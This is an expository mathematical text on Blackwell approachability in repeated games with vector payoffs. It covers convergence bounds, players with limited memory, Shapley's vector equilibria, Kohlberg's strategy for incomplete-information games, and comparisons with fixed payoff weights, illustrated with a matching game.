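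For convex targets, Perchet also gives a bound that falls exponentially in $\eta^2 n$. By contrast, the post *Blackwell Approachability* on the blog Que-sais je? claims that Blackwell's original strategy does not reach the rate $1/\sqrt n$ with high probability, and that the player should steer the average of the expected payoffs instead.

The post is too pessimistic about the original strategy. The random part of the cross term is never larger than $K$ times the current gap, so the same step-by-step argument works for the exponential of $n^2\delta_n^2$, suitably scaled, as well as for $n^2\delta_n^2$ itself. It gives

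$$P(\delta_n \ge \eta) \le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{\eta^2 n}{4K^2}\Big)$$

for any single round $n$. With $K = 1$, the chance of being 0.2 or more from the target after 1,000 rounds is below 0.01 percent. The bound on $E[\delta_n^2]$ alone would only show that it is at most 2.5 percent.

### Why no strategy is faster in every game

In one simple game, the player and the opponent each choose heads or tails. The payoff is 1 if they match and $-1$ if they don't, and the target is the single number 0. The player can approach this target by tossing a fair coin in every round.

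But if the opponent tosses a fair coin in every round, the payoffs are independent and equally likely to be 1 or $-1$ whatever the player does, so the expected square of their average is exactly $1/n$. This equals the upper bound $K^2/n$, since $K = 1$ here, so no strategy can improve on that bound. The typical distance is about $0.8/\sqrt n$, the usual error in estimating an average from $n$ coin tosses. The player needs a hundred times as many rounds to make this distance ten times smaller.

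Perchet, who gives this example in terms of coin tosses, concludes that approachability extends the strong law of large numbers, under which the average of many independent random results settles at its expected value, to results that an opponent can influence. The proof of approachability also shares a condition with Kolmogorov's version of the strong law. Payoffs need not be bounded, as long as their expected squared lengths, each divided by the square of its round number, have a finite sum that does not depend on the opponent. The payoffs can therefore grow slowly over time.

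### Eight rounds of the matching game

In the matching game, the average payoff lies below the diagonal if the player's numbers so far add up to more than the opponent's. The gap then points in the direction $(1, -1)$, so the scalar payoff is proportional to $x - y$ and the safe choice is $x = 0$. If the player's total is smaller, the safe choice is $x = 1$. At a tie, the average is on the diagonal and any choice is safe, so we assume the player chooses $1/2$.

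Suppose the opponent plays 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The player's lead is the player's total minus the opponent's.

| Round | Lead before the round | Player | Opponent | Average payoff | Distance to the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | (0.500, 1.000) | 0.354 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | (0.750, 1.000) | 0.177 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | (0.833, 0.667) | 0.118 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 | (0.625, 0.750) | 0.088 |
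| 5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | (0.700, 0.600) | 0.071 |
| 6 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | (0.583, 0.500) | 0.059 |
| 7 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 | (0.500, 0.571) | 0.051 |
| 8 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | (0.5625, 0.625) | 0.044 |

In rounds 3, 4, 5 and 7 the two numbers are as far apart as possible, but the distance still falls each time. After eight rounds the distance is about 0.044, compared with the general bound of $K/\sqrt n = 0.5$.

The distance shrinks like $1/n$ because the lead always stays between $-1$ and 1. A player who is ahead plays 0, so the lead stays the same or falls by at most 1. A player who is behind plays 1, so the deficit stays the same, shrinks, or turns into a lead smaller than 1. The distance after $n$ rounds is therefore at most $1/(n\sqrt 2)$.

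The general proof must account for sideways steps like the walker's, but in this game a sideways step runs along the diagonal and does not change the distance to it. Chance does not slow the player down either, because the safe choices 0 and 1 involve no randomizing. Even a player who could only choose 0 or 1, and tossed a coin at each tie, would keep the lead between $-1$ and 1.

Against an opponent who plays only 0 and 1, this strategy is the same as starting with $1/2$ and then copying the opponent's previous number, because the player is behind after every 1 from the opponent and ahead after every 0. The two rules differ against other numbers. For example, if the opponent opens with 0.6, a copier plays 0.6 next, but a player using Blackwell's strategy plays 1.

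### What the player has to observe

In the standard theory, the player sees all the opponent's past actions, but Blackwell's strategy uses only the average payoff. Perchet notes that a player who sees each round's vector payoff can therefore follow the strategy without knowing the opponent's actions.

The player can also replace each actual payoff with its expected value $g(x_n, b_n)$, where $x_n$ is the player's mixed action and $b_n$ is the opponent's action. This removes the randomness of the player's own draws. The 2013 paper *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* uses such payoffs and proves a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ for them that holds for every sequence of opposing actions, not just on average. The average of the actual payoffs differs from the average of the expected ones only by random error, which is also of order $1/\sqrt n$.

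Katz showed that a player who learns nothing about the opponent needs a single mixed action that guarantees the target, even if the player sees their own past actions. The opponent's moves cannot affect how often such a player chooses each action. With positive probability, these frequencies come arbitrarily close to some mixed action $p$ infinitely often. If the opponent has a reply $q$ that puts $g(p, q)$ outside the target set, the opponent can play $q$ forever, and the average payoff will keep returning close to $g(p, q)$.

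By contrast, when the target is convex, a player who sees the opponent's actions but forgets their own does as well as one who remembers them. The player knows their own strategy, so they can work out their own mixed action in each round from the opponent's actions, and then steer the average of the expected payoffs.

Katz also considered a referee who sends the player a random signal after each round, with probabilities that depend on both sides' actions. If the probability distributions for the different pairs of actions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the player can approach exactly the same convex sets as with full information. For example, a signal that names the true pair 90 percent of the time and a random pair otherwise is enough. This works because the player can estimate how often each action pair occurred from the long-run frequencies of the signals.

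### Playing with a limited memory

To update the average, the player needs to know how many rounds have passed, and that number grows without limit. A player with bounded recall remembers only the last $k$ rounds. Lehrer and Solan (2003), in *No-Regret with Bounded Computational Capacity*, prove that such a player can bring the average payoff to within $C/\sqrt k$ of any approachable convex set, where $C$ is a constant, but the distance may not shrink further however long the game lasts.

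The player can follow Blackwell's strategy for a block of $k$ rounds, then forget everything and start again. The average payoff in each block is close to the target in expectation, and because the target is convex, the average over many blocks is close to it too.

A player who remembers only the last $k$ rounds does not know where the current block began. The player therefore marks the start of each block by repeating one action about $\sqrt k$ times, and breaks up any later run of that length with a different action. These signals take up at most about $2\sqrt k$ rounds per block. For $k = 10{,}000$, that is about 200 rounds, or 2 percent of the block.

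Lehrer and Solan also consider finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. If each player has two actions, an automaton that remembers every possible history of a 100-round block needs around $4^{100}$ states, a number with 61 digits. But Blackwell's strategy depends only on how often each pair of actions has occurred, so an automaton can track just those counts, which takes about 4.4 million states.

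The reliance on convexity is unavoidable. *Approachability with bounded memory* (Lehrer and Solan, 2009) shows that a player with bounded recall or a finite automaton can get arbitrarily close to a closed set, given enough memory, exactly when the set contains a convex approachable set. Their earlier paper, *Excludability and Bounded Computational Capacity Strategies* (2003), proves that the opponent can exclude every other closed set against players with bounded recall.

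For some convex targets, a player with a short memory can do as well as one who remembers every round. For example, a player who copies the opponent's previous number needs to remember only one round, and the average payoff converges to the diagonal.

### Why a moving average can fail

Restarting every $k$ rounds is clumsy. It would seem more natural to apply Blackwell's strategy in every round to the average of the last $k$ payoffs. Lehrer and Solan wrote that this would be more elegant, but they could not prove that it works. Andriy Zapechelnyuk found that it can go wrong. Perchet illustrates the problem with the following game, in which the player picks the row:

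| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| **Bottom** | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The target is the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. If the second coordinate of the average is too high, the safe action is Bottom, which always gives 0 in that coordinate. If the first is too high, the safe action is Top.

Suppose the player remembers the last $k$ rounds, the first half Top–Left and the second half Top–Right. Their average payoff is $(0, 0)$. The opponent keeps playing Right and the player switches to Bottom. Each new payoff of $(-1, 0)$ replaces an old $(0, -1)$ in memory, so the second coordinate of the moving average rises even though the player is making the safe choice. After $k/2$ rounds the moving average is $(-1/2, 1/2)$, at distance $1/2$ from the target.

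The opponent then plays Left, which brings the moving average back to $(0, 0)$ after another $k/2$ rounds. The same thing happens with the coordinates swapped, and the cycle repeats roughly every $2k$ rounds. A longer memory makes the cycle longer but does not reduce the distance.

The payoffs cancel over a full cycle, so the average over the whole game converges to the target in this example. Perchet points out that the cycle therefore shows only how the moving average behaves. Zapechelnyuk's *Better-Reply Dynamics with Bounded Recall* is about a player who wants to earn on average as much as the best reply to the opponent's overall frequencies of play. It shows that a player who uses a "better-reply" strategy may miss this goal however long their recall is.

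*Online Learning with Bounded Recall* (Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2022) extends the result to many standard learning rules. Regret here is the amount per round by which the best single action would have beaten the player over the whole game, and keeping it low is a problem of approaching a target set. If a player applies one of these rules to only the last $M$ rounds, some reward sequences keep the regret above a fixed positive level, however large $M$ is. The same is true of any fixed rule that ignores the order of the remembered rewards.

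Restarting every $M$ rounds avoids the problem. With $d$ actions, it gives regret of order $\sqrt{(\log d)/M}$, and Schneider and Vodrahalli prove that no rule with the same recall can guarantee a better order. This is because $M$ observations are too few to reliably distinguish an action that earns $1/2$ on average from one that earns $1/2 + 1/\sqrt M$.

They also found a rule that reaches this order without restarting on a fixed schedule. In each round, the player picks a random starting point within the last $M$ rounds and runs an ordinary learning rule on everything since then. This window almost always includes the most recent rounds and rarely includes the oldest, so the rule gives more weight to recent rounds.

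### Measuring distance by the worst coordinate

The bounds so far use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared misses in each coordinate. Suppose each of the $d$ coordinates of every payoff lies between $-1$ and 1, and the target is again the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. A payoff vector can then be as long as $\sqrt d$. Because the target is a cone, Blackwell's strategy guarantees that the expected distance from the average payoff to the target is at most $\sqrt{d/n}$ after $n$ rounds. With 1,000 coordinates and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.32.

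A player may care more about the worst single coordinate than about the combined miss. The worst miss is never larger than the Euclidean distance, so the same bound applies, but a different strategy does much better. It replaces the squared distance with a smooth version of the maximum,

$$\Phi(z) = \frac{1}{\eta} \log \sum_{k=1}^{d} e^{\eta z_k},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive number that the player chooses. This function always lies between the largest coordinate of $z$ and that coordinate plus $(\log d)/\eta$.

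Let $G_n$ be the total payoff after $n$ rounds, with coordinates $G_{n,k}$. Instead of the gap, the player uses weights proportional to $e^{\eta G_{n,k}}$ and plays the safe mixed action for those weights. The coordinates with the highest totals get most of the weight. Because the weights are all positive, the corresponding half-space through zero contains the target, so a safe action exists.

The proof has the same structure as before. The safe action makes the first-order change in $\Phi(G_n)$ at most zero in expectation, and the curvature of $\Phi$ adds at most $\eta$ per round. Since $\Phi$ starts at $(\log d)/\eta$, the expected worst miss after $n$ rounds is at most

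$$\eta + \frac{\log d}{\eta n} = 2\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}} \quad \text{if } \eta = \sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 coordinates and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.05. With a million coordinates and the same number of rounds, it rises to only about 0.07. In that case $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 10, which is useless as a bound because no coordinate can miss by more than 1.

This choice of $\eta$ requires the player to know the length of the game. Perchet removes this requirement by restarting the strategy in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... rounds, each with its own $\eta$. He also covers targets with both a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate by treating these as $2d$ separate limits. The bound for these targets is $14\sqrt{\log(2d)/n}$, which has a larger constant but grows just as slowly in $d$. Other approachability algorithms come from online optimization, where exponential weights of this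 kind are a standard tool.

The choice of distance affects how quickly the average payoff gets close to a convex target set by that measure, but not whether the set is approachable. The Euclidean distance can be large even when the largest miss in any coordinate is small. If each of 1,000 coordinates misses by 0.05, the Euclidean distance is about 1.6.

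## Why the goal is a set and not an equilibrium

Blackwell's strategy takes the target set as given. Game theorists more often look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The two approaches differ when payoffs are vectors, but they agree when the payoff is a single number and one side's gain is the other's loss. If such a game has value $v$, the player's equilibrium strategy also guarantees at least $v$ on average against every opponent.

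### What an equilibrium requires

We can't check that neither side gains from a change without knowing what counts as a gain. Suppose the player has two answers to the opponent's move, one giving (3, 1) and the other (1, 3). Neither vector is larger, so neither answer is the best reply. The answers aren't tied either, because a slight improvement to the first would break a tie, but (3.1, 1) is still not larger than (1, 3). Hamel and Löhne (2017), in *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs*, draw this distinction between a player who is indifferent and one who is undecided. They also explain why it rarely helps to take the best value of each coordinate separately. Here that would give (3, 3), which the player cannot get.

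To specify a target set, the player only has to sort the payoff vectors into acceptable and unacceptable ones, without ranking the acceptable ones. This sorting is still a value judgment, and Blackwell's theory doesn't cover how to make it.

An equilibrium also depends on what the opponent wants. In the matching game, suppose the player wants both coordinates to be large and therefore plays $x = 1$. The equilibrium payoff is then (1, 0) if the opponent wants the second coordinate to be small, and (1, 1) if the opponent wants it to be large. If the opponent is a crowd of people with unknown aims, we cannot compute an equilibrium. The copying rule brings the average payoff to the diagonal in all these cases.

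Even when the player knows the opponent's aims, an equilibrium payoff depends on the opponent playing its equilibrium strategy. In a zero-sum game with a scalar payoff, an opponent who departs from that strategy cannot make the player worse off. In other games, the departure may leave the player much worse off. Approachability requires the player's strategy to work against every strategy the opponent might use.

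### Shapley's equilibrium points

The main alternative to Blackwell's approach came from Lloyd Shapley at RAND, eight months after Blackwell's paper appeared. Shapley (1956), in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, was responding to a practical problem from an operations research group where Fred Rigby had worked. The group studied a battle in which one side tried to delay the other's troops, and each pair of plans led to some delay and some losses. In a note to the published version, Shapley and Rigby (1959), *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, Rigby recalls that efforts to find an exchange rate between delay and losses "failed completely". The group made up several sets of weights and solved the resulting games, which he calls "a rather unsatisfactory expedient".

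Shapley assumed that the player wants every coordinate to be large, that the opponent wants every coordinate to be small, and that neither has a view on which coordinates matter more. He then defined two kinds of equilibrium:

- In a strong equilibrium, neither side can improve any coordinate by changing its own mixed action without making another coordinate worse.
- In a weak equilibrium, neither side can improve all the coordinates at once.

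Every strong equilibrium is also a weak one. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) uses the more recent name "Pareto-Nash equilibrium" for the strong kind.

Shapley's theorem connects these equilibria with those of ordinary scalar games. Suppose the player has a list of weights $\alpha$ and the opponent has a list $\beta$, where the weights in each list are nonnegative and not all zero. The player tries to make $\alpha \cdot g(x, y)$ large, and the opponent tries to make $\beta \cdot g(x, y)$ small. A pair $(x, y)$ is a weak equilibrium of the vector game exactly when it is an equilibrium of this scalar game for some choice of weights. It is a strong equilibrium exactly when those weights can all be chosen positive.

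In one direction, if all the player's weights are positive, any change that improved one coordinate and worsened none would raise the weighted sum, so a player who has maximized that sum cannot make such a change. The other direction uses a flat boundary, as the proof about the response condition did. At a weak equilibrium, the player's menu $T(y)$ contains no vector that is larger than the equilibrium payoff in every coordinate. The menu and the set of all such larger vectors are both convex, so a flat boundary separates them, and a vector perpendicular to that boundary gives the weights.

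For strong equilibria, Shapley also needs the menu to have flat sides, which it does when the player has finitely many actions. If the menu were a disc, its highest point would meet the condition for a strong equilibrium, because every other point has a lower second coordinate. But that point maximizes the weighted sum of the coordinates only when the weights are (0, 1), and one of those is zero.

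It follows that every such game has an equilibrium. One can give both sides the same positive weights and solve the resulting zero-sum game. This does not find all the equilibria, however, as Corley, in *Games with Vector Payoffs*, shows with the following example. The player picks the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| **Bottom** | (1, −2) | (0, 0) |

Bottom–Right is a strong equilibrium. If the player switches to Top, the first coordinate improves for the player and the second gets worse, and if the opponent switches to Left, the second improves for the opponent and the first gets worse. But no single set of weights gives both of them a reason to stay, because the player has one only if the second coordinate counts at least twice as much as the first, and the opponent only if the first counts at least twice as much as the second.

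The player and the opponent have opposed interests in each coordinate, but if they weight the coordinates differently, the scalar game is no longer zero-sum and the player's equilibrium strategy loses its guarantee. Suppose the player's weights are (1, 3). At Bottom–Right, the player's weighted score is 0. If the opponent actually weights the coordinates equally, it will prefer Left, and the player's score will drop to −5. The player could have guaranteed an expected score of −5/6 against any opponent by playing Top with probability 5/6.

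There may also be very many equilibria. In this game, a pair of mixed actions is a strong equilibrium whenever the probabilities of Top and Left both lie outside the range from 1/3 to 2/3. These pairs alone make up four ninths of all pairs of mixed actions. Rigby thought this should not disappoint anyone, because a vector payoff means that the analyst has failed to answer some question about values, and an analysis without that answer cannot be expected to produce a single solution. He still thought the equilibria worth having, because they narrow down the comparisons between weights that someone has to make.

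A further difficulty is that the two sides may have to agree on which equilibrium to play. In a scalar zero-sum game they don't, since any equilibrium strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. According to Hamel and Löhne, Robert Aumann believed that this also held for Shapley's equilibria, but Corley found a counterexample:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
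| **Top** | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| **Bottom** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Top–Left is an equilibrium. So is the pair in which the player chooses Top with probability 1/4 and the opponent chooses Left with probability 3/4. If the player chooses Top, as in the first equilibrium, and the opponent mixes as in the second, the expected payoff is (1/4, 1). This combination is not an equilibrium, because the opponent could lower the payoff to (0, 1) by always choosing Left.

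Hamel and Löhne conclude that a player who wants protection should look for it directly. In their approach, the player compares mixed actions $x$ by the whole region $R(x)$ of payoffs the opponent can bring about. When the payoffs are losses, one mixed action is better than another if its region, extended to include all smaller losses, fits strictly inside the other's extended region.

In one example, Top costs the player (0, 0) or (4, 4), depending on the opponent, and Bottom costs (3, 1) or (1, 3). By this test, the unbeaten mixed actions are those that put at least two thirds of the probability on Bottom. The player still has to choose among them, but can see each one's worst case beforehand. This method applies to a single round, and here too the player's guarantee is a region.

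### Opposed aims in the matching game

Shapley's strong and weak equilibria are very different in the matching game. Suppose again that the player wants both coordinates of $(x, y)$ to be large and the opponent wants both to be small. With any positive weights, the player chooses $x = 1$ and the opponent chooses $y = 0$, so this pair is the only strong equilibrium. But every pair is a weak equilibrium, because the player can change only the first coordinate and the opponent only the second, so neither can improve both.

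The strong equilibrium payoff, (1, 0), is a corner of the square, as far from the diagonal as a payoff can be. The diagonal suits a player who wants the two coordinates to be equal. A player who only wants large coordinates has no reason to approach it. If the opponent always plays 0, copying the opponent leads to an average near (0, 0), while playing $x = 1$ earns (1, 0).

Playing $x = 1$ guarantees a payoff on the right-hand edge of the square, whatever the opponent does. Narrowing this set to the single point (1, 0) requires a prediction about the opponent. If that prediction is wrong and the opponent plays 0.7, the payoff is (1, 0.7).

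### A fixed target and a moving average

The target set is part of the game's description, like the payoff table. Katz calls it "preassigned", and the player may not change it later to fit the results.

The average payoff, however, need not converge. Suppose the player starts with 0 and then copies the opponent's previous number, while the opponent plays 0 in the first round, 1 in the next 9, 0 in the next 90, 1 in the next 900, and so on. The average of the opponent's numbers is 0.9 after 10 rounds, 0.09 after 100, about 0.91 after 1,000 and about 0.09 after 10,000. The average payoff approaches the diagonal but keeps moving up and down along it, with each swing taking ten times as long as the last.

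The player here controls the average payoff's distance to the diagonal, and the opponent controls its position along the diagonal. Blackwell's strategy doesn't change this, because it allows any action while the average is inside the target set. Perchet mentions that approachability can also be thought of as keeping the average from leaving the set, rather than bringing it there.

A player should therefore put a vector into the target set only if they would accept it as the long-run result. Including only the best vectors can make the set unapproachable. For example, a player in the matching game who wants the two numbers to agree on something high might choose the upper half of the diagonal. That set does not touch the bottom edge of the square, so the opponent can keep the average payoff out of it by always playing 0. Enlarging a set can make it approachable, but it also weakens the guarantee.

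### When a single point can be the target

A player who could approach a single point would know the long-run average payoff in advance. By the response condition, a player can approach a point exactly when it lies in every menu $T(y)$, meaning that the player can achieve that expected payoff against each mixed action $y$ of the opponent. In terms of half-spaces, the player must be able to keep every weighted sum of the coordinates at or below its value at the point, and also be able to keep it at or above that value.

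Steering the average payoff to a single point is a demanding goal even when the payoff is one number. Suppose the opponent alone decides whether the player earns 0 or 1. The value of the game is 0, and the set of all numbers from 0 upward is approachable. The point 0 is not approachable, because the opponent can choose 1 in every round. So even with single-number payoffs, the minimax theorem guarantees that the player can approach a set whose lower end is the value.

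In the matching game no single point is approachable, because the opponent controls the second coordinate. But if the payoff were the difference $x - y$ instead of the pair $(x, y)$, the natural target would be the point 0, which the player can approach by copying the opponent. Recording only the difference removes the coordinate along which the opponent could move the average. So whether the target is a point depends partly on what the player chooses to measure.

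### The contest as a zero-sum game

Equilibrium also has a place in approachability theory. Telgarsky regards the equilibrium structure of Blackwell's game as its basic puzzle. Suppose the player wins if the average payoff converges to the target set, and the opponent wins if it stays a fixed distance away. For a convex target, one side always has a winning strategy. Pairing that strategy with any strategy of the other side gives an equilibrium, because the winner has nothing to gain by switching and the loser cannot change the result. Both sides can rank these two results even if they cannot rank the payoff vectors.

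Some non-convex sets are neither approachable nor excludable, so the contest may have no winner in this sense. Telgarsky restored the dichotomy by requiring only that the opponent make the average leave the neighborhood of the set again and again. In *Weak Approachability* (1992), Nicolas Vieille restored it differently, by proving that one side or the other can always succeed if the strategies may depend on the length of the game.

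Telgarsky's description of a third participant makes it clearer why a single round is harder to analyze. For a convex target $S$ with bounds $h(w)$, the distance from the payoff to $S$ is

$$\max_{\|w\| \le 1}\, \big( w \cdot g(x, y) - h(w) \big).$$

We can treat the direction $w$ as the move of a third participant who, like the opponent, wants this number to be large. This three-way game has an equilibrium, in which no one can gain by changing their move alone. But the equilibrium does not protect the player if the opponent and the third participant change their moves together.

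In the matching game, $x = y = 1/2$ and $w = (0, 0)$ form such an equilibrium, with a distance of 0. If only the opponent changes strategy, the number stays at 0 because $w$ is zero. If only the third participant changes strategy, the number cannot rise above 0 because the payoff is already on the diagonal. But if the opponent switches to $y = 1$ and the third participant to $w = (-1, 1)/\sqrt 2$, the number rises to about 0.35, the distance the player could not avoid in a single round.

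Repetition helps because the player chooses a new $x$ in every round, while the third participant chooses only one direction, which applies to the average payoff. In each round, Blackwell's strategy chooses $x$ to guard against the direction that would currently suit the third participant best.

### Playing against someone who knows more

Approachability can also solve a zero-sum game with scalar payoffs when one side lacks information. Perchet suggests that this may be the first and most important use of the theory. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced the model in the 1960s. Chance picks one of several payoff tables, and only the opponent learns which one. The two sides then play that table repeatedly, seeing each other's actions but not the payoffs.

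*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives an example with two equally likely payoff tables, A and B. The opponent picks the row and the player picks the column. The player loses 1 to the opponent at Top–Left in table A and at Bottom–Right in table B. All other payoffs are 0.

An opponent who plays Top in table A and Bottom in table B does well in the first round but reveals which table is in use, so the player can then choose the column where it loses nothing. If the opponent instead ignores what it knows and tosses a fair coin in every round to choose between Top and Bottom, it earns 1/4 per round on average whatever the player does. It cannot do better in the long run, so the value of the game is 1/4.

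The player can hold the opponent to 1/4, but tossing a fair coin is not enough, because the opponent can then play Top in table A and Bottom in table B forever and earn 1/2. In the proof Renault gives for the value, the player works out from the opponent's actions how likely each table is, and plays optimally for those probabilities. This requires knowing the opponent's strategy, since what an action reveals about the table depends on how the opponent chooses it.

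Kohlberg (1975) used approachability to construct an optimal strategy without that knowledge in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*. The vector payoff lists the player's loss in each table. Top–Left gives (1, 0), Bottom–Right gives (0, 1), and the other two pairs give (0, 0). The player does not know which coordinate is the actual loss, but can compute both from the actions. The target set consists of all vectors with both coordinates at most 1/4.

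This set satisfies the response condition. If the opponent plays Top with probability $t$, the player can play Left with probability $1 - t$. Both coordinates are then $t(1 - t)$, which is never more than 1/4. Blackwell's strategy therefore keeps the long-run average payment at or below 1/4 in whichever table is real. For example, if the opponent plays Top in every round, the player over time chooses Left in at most about a quarter of the rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the opponent's expected average exceeds 1/4 by at most 0.02.

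The same idea works for any finite number of tables. Let $u(q)$ be the value of a single round if chance picked the table with probabilities $q$ and neither side knew the result. Let $\mathrm{cav}\,u$ be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. Aumann and Maschler proved that the repeated game with probabilities $p$ has the value $\mathrm{cav}\,u(p)$. To hold the opponent to that value, the player chooses a limit $\ell_k$ for the payment in each table $k$ such that

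$$\ell \cdot p = \mathrm{cav}\,u(p) \quad \text{and} \quad \ell \cdot q \ge \mathrm{cav}\,u(q) \ \text{ for all } q.$$

Such limits exist because a concave function has a flat surface that touches it at $p$ and is never below it. The target is the set of vectors within all the limits. For a direction $q$ whose entries are nonnegative and add up to 1, the half-space condition requires that the player can keep the weighted payment at or below $\ell \cdot q$. The player can do this by holding the payment down to $u(q)$, which is at most $\ell \cdot q$. Directions with a negative entry need no check because the target is unbounded in those directions. Once the average is within the limits, the expected payment is at most $\ell \cdot p$, the value of the game.

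The limits may be higher than the value of the average table. In another of Renault's examples, $u(1/2)$ is 0, but the opponent can earn 1 per round by revealing part of the secret. It chooses a row once, taking Top with probability 3/4 in table A and 1/4 in table B, and then repeats that row forever. The player's lowest approachable common limit for the two tables is therefore 1.

### Predicting what both sides will do

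Kohlberg's strategy limits the player's loss, but an outsider cannot use it to predict which rows and columns the two sides will choose. An outsider who knows what each side wants can use equilibrium analysis to predict this. In the matching game with opposed aims, the outsider would predict from the strong equilibrium that the player will choose 1 and the opponent 0. Knowing that the diagonal is approachable does not help predict how either side will behave, since the player may not want to approach it.

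A player can also benefit from knowing how the opponent reacts. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) contrasts this situation with approachability. It considers a player who judges the results by one fixed set of weights but may act on another. Different weights lead to different actions, and the opponent responds to those actions, so the weights that best describe the player's aims may not be the best ones to act on.

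One algorithm holds a set of weights fixed for a block of rounds, learns which actions score well under those weights, and then evaluates the whole block using the player's true weights. In a test game with two equilibria, play converged to the player's preferred equilibrium in about 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 50 percent when the player did not adapt the weights.

This gain depends on an opponent that responds to its own payoffs. Asadollahi and colleagues note that changing the weights cannot be expected to improve the worst case against a fully hostile opponent, which is the case approachability covers. Shapley thought the arguments for his equilibria were less compelling when the two sides are not direct rivals, although predictions of joint behavior would often be most useful in those games. Approachability can contribute to such predictions through internal regret, which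 is low when a side would have gained little by replacing any one of its actions with another every time it played that action. If every side uses approachability to keep its internal regret low, the frequencies of their joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria, a broader class in which the sides may coordinate through signals from a common source.

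## How approachability differs from weighting the payoffs

Perchet presents the target set as Blackwell's alternative to the simpler methods of combining the objectives with externally chosen weights or optimizing them one after another in a given order. Blackwell's half-spaces still have weights, and Shapley's theorem finds equilibria by giving each side a list of weights.

When the target set is a half-space, a weighted sum can replace it, because a payoff is in the half-space exactly when its weighted sum is within a fixed bound. A player who knows how many liters of fuel a late parcel is worth, and cares only about the total, can therefore use the weighted sum alone.

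Any other convex target is an intersection of several half-spaces, often infinitely many, each with its own weights and bound. Each half-space defines one weighted-sum game, and the player has to meet all the bounds with a single sequence of actions.

Blackwell's strategy uses one set of weights at a time and recomputes it after every round. Shimkin (2015), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, calls these weights "steering directions". They describe how the average payoff currently misses the target rather than what the player values, so they can be negative. A player who wants more of every coordinate should never give one a negative weight, since Asadollahi and colleagues show that nonnegative weights always respect such a preference. But in the matching game, a player whose average is below the diagonal has to give $x$ a negative weight and $y$ a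 positive one to bring the average up to the diagonal.

### Fixed weights

Suppose a player in the matching game tries to make $w_1 x + w_2 y$ large, with fixed weights. If $w_1$ is positive, the best choice is $x = 1$ in every round. The player cannot influence the opponent's term, $w_2 y$, so watching the opponent doesn't help. If the opponent always plays 0, the average payoff stays at $(1, 0)$, about 0.707 from the diagonal. If $w_1$ is negative, the player always chooses $x = 0$, and an opponent who always plays 1 keeps the average at the same distance on the other side. If $w_1$ is zero, every $x$ scores the same, so the player may copy the opponent but has no reason to.

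Blackwell's strategy depends on weights that respond to the history of play, so the player can't replace them with fixed weights equal to their average over time. Against an opponent who alternates between 0 and 1, the weights keep changing sign and nearly cancel, so their average gives the player no guidance.

Fixed weights can also fail when the player simply wants every coordinate to be small. The game with two possible payoff tables, which Kohlberg's method solved, had the following vector losses. The opponent picks the row and the player picks the column:

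| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Bottom** | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The player can approach the set where both losses are at most 1/4. Suppose the player instead gives the first loss weight $p$ and the second weight $1 - p$. The safe mixed action is to play Left with probability $1 - p$, which holds the expected weighted loss to $p(1 - p)$. But if the opponent always plays Top, the first loss averages $1 - p$, and if the opponent always plays Bottom, the second averages $p$. At least one of these averages is 1/2 or more, which is at least twice the limit of 1/4.

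We can work out exactly which pairs of limits the player can enforce in this game. Call the limits $a$ and $b$. If the opponent plays Top with probability $t$, the player needs a probability $\ell$ of playing Left such that $t\ell \le a$ and $(1-t)(1-\ell) \le b$. Such an $\ell$ exists exactly when

$$\frac{a}{t} + \frac{b}{1 - t} \ge 1.$$

The left side reaches its minimum, $(\sqrt a + \sqrt b)^2$, when $t$ is proportional to $\sqrt a$. By the response condition, the player can approach the set with limits $a$ and $b$ exactly when $\sqrt a + \sqrt b \ge 1$. Like (1/4, 1/4), the pairs (0.36, 0.16) and (0.01, 0.81) satisfy this with equality.

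A player who does have weights can use them to choose a target. For the weights $p$ and $1 - p$, take the limits $(1-p)^2$ and $p^2$. Their square roots add up to 1, so the target is approachable, and their weighted sum is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

This gives the same guarantee for the weighted loss as before, but it also limits each loss separately. With equal weights, the limit on each loss is 1/4, whereas the opponent can push either loss up to 1/2 against the fixed mixed action. However, the player has to respond to what happens, and the limits hold only in the long run.

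### A function of the average or the average of a function

A weighted sum treats all points on a flat boundary alike. The player could instead use a curved criterion, such as scoring each round of the matching game by its payoff's distance from the diagonal. The safest choice is again $x = 1/2$, with a worst-case distance of about 0.354. If the opponent always plays 0, the average payoff stays at $(1/2, 0)$, which is that distance from the diagonal.

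No cleverer strategy improves the guarantee for this score. If the opponent tosses a fair coin between 0 and 1 in every round, the expected value of $|x - y|$ is 1/2 whatever $x$ is, so the distances average about 0.354 against every strategy of the player. Yet the player can bring the distance of the average payoff down to zero. The following table compares the two measures after an even number of rounds:

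| Opponent | Player | Average of the distances | Distance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Always 1/2 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Always 0 | Copies, starting with 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates 1, 0 | Always 1/2 | 0.354 | 0 |
| Alternates 1, 0 | Copies, starting with 0 | 0.707 | 0 |

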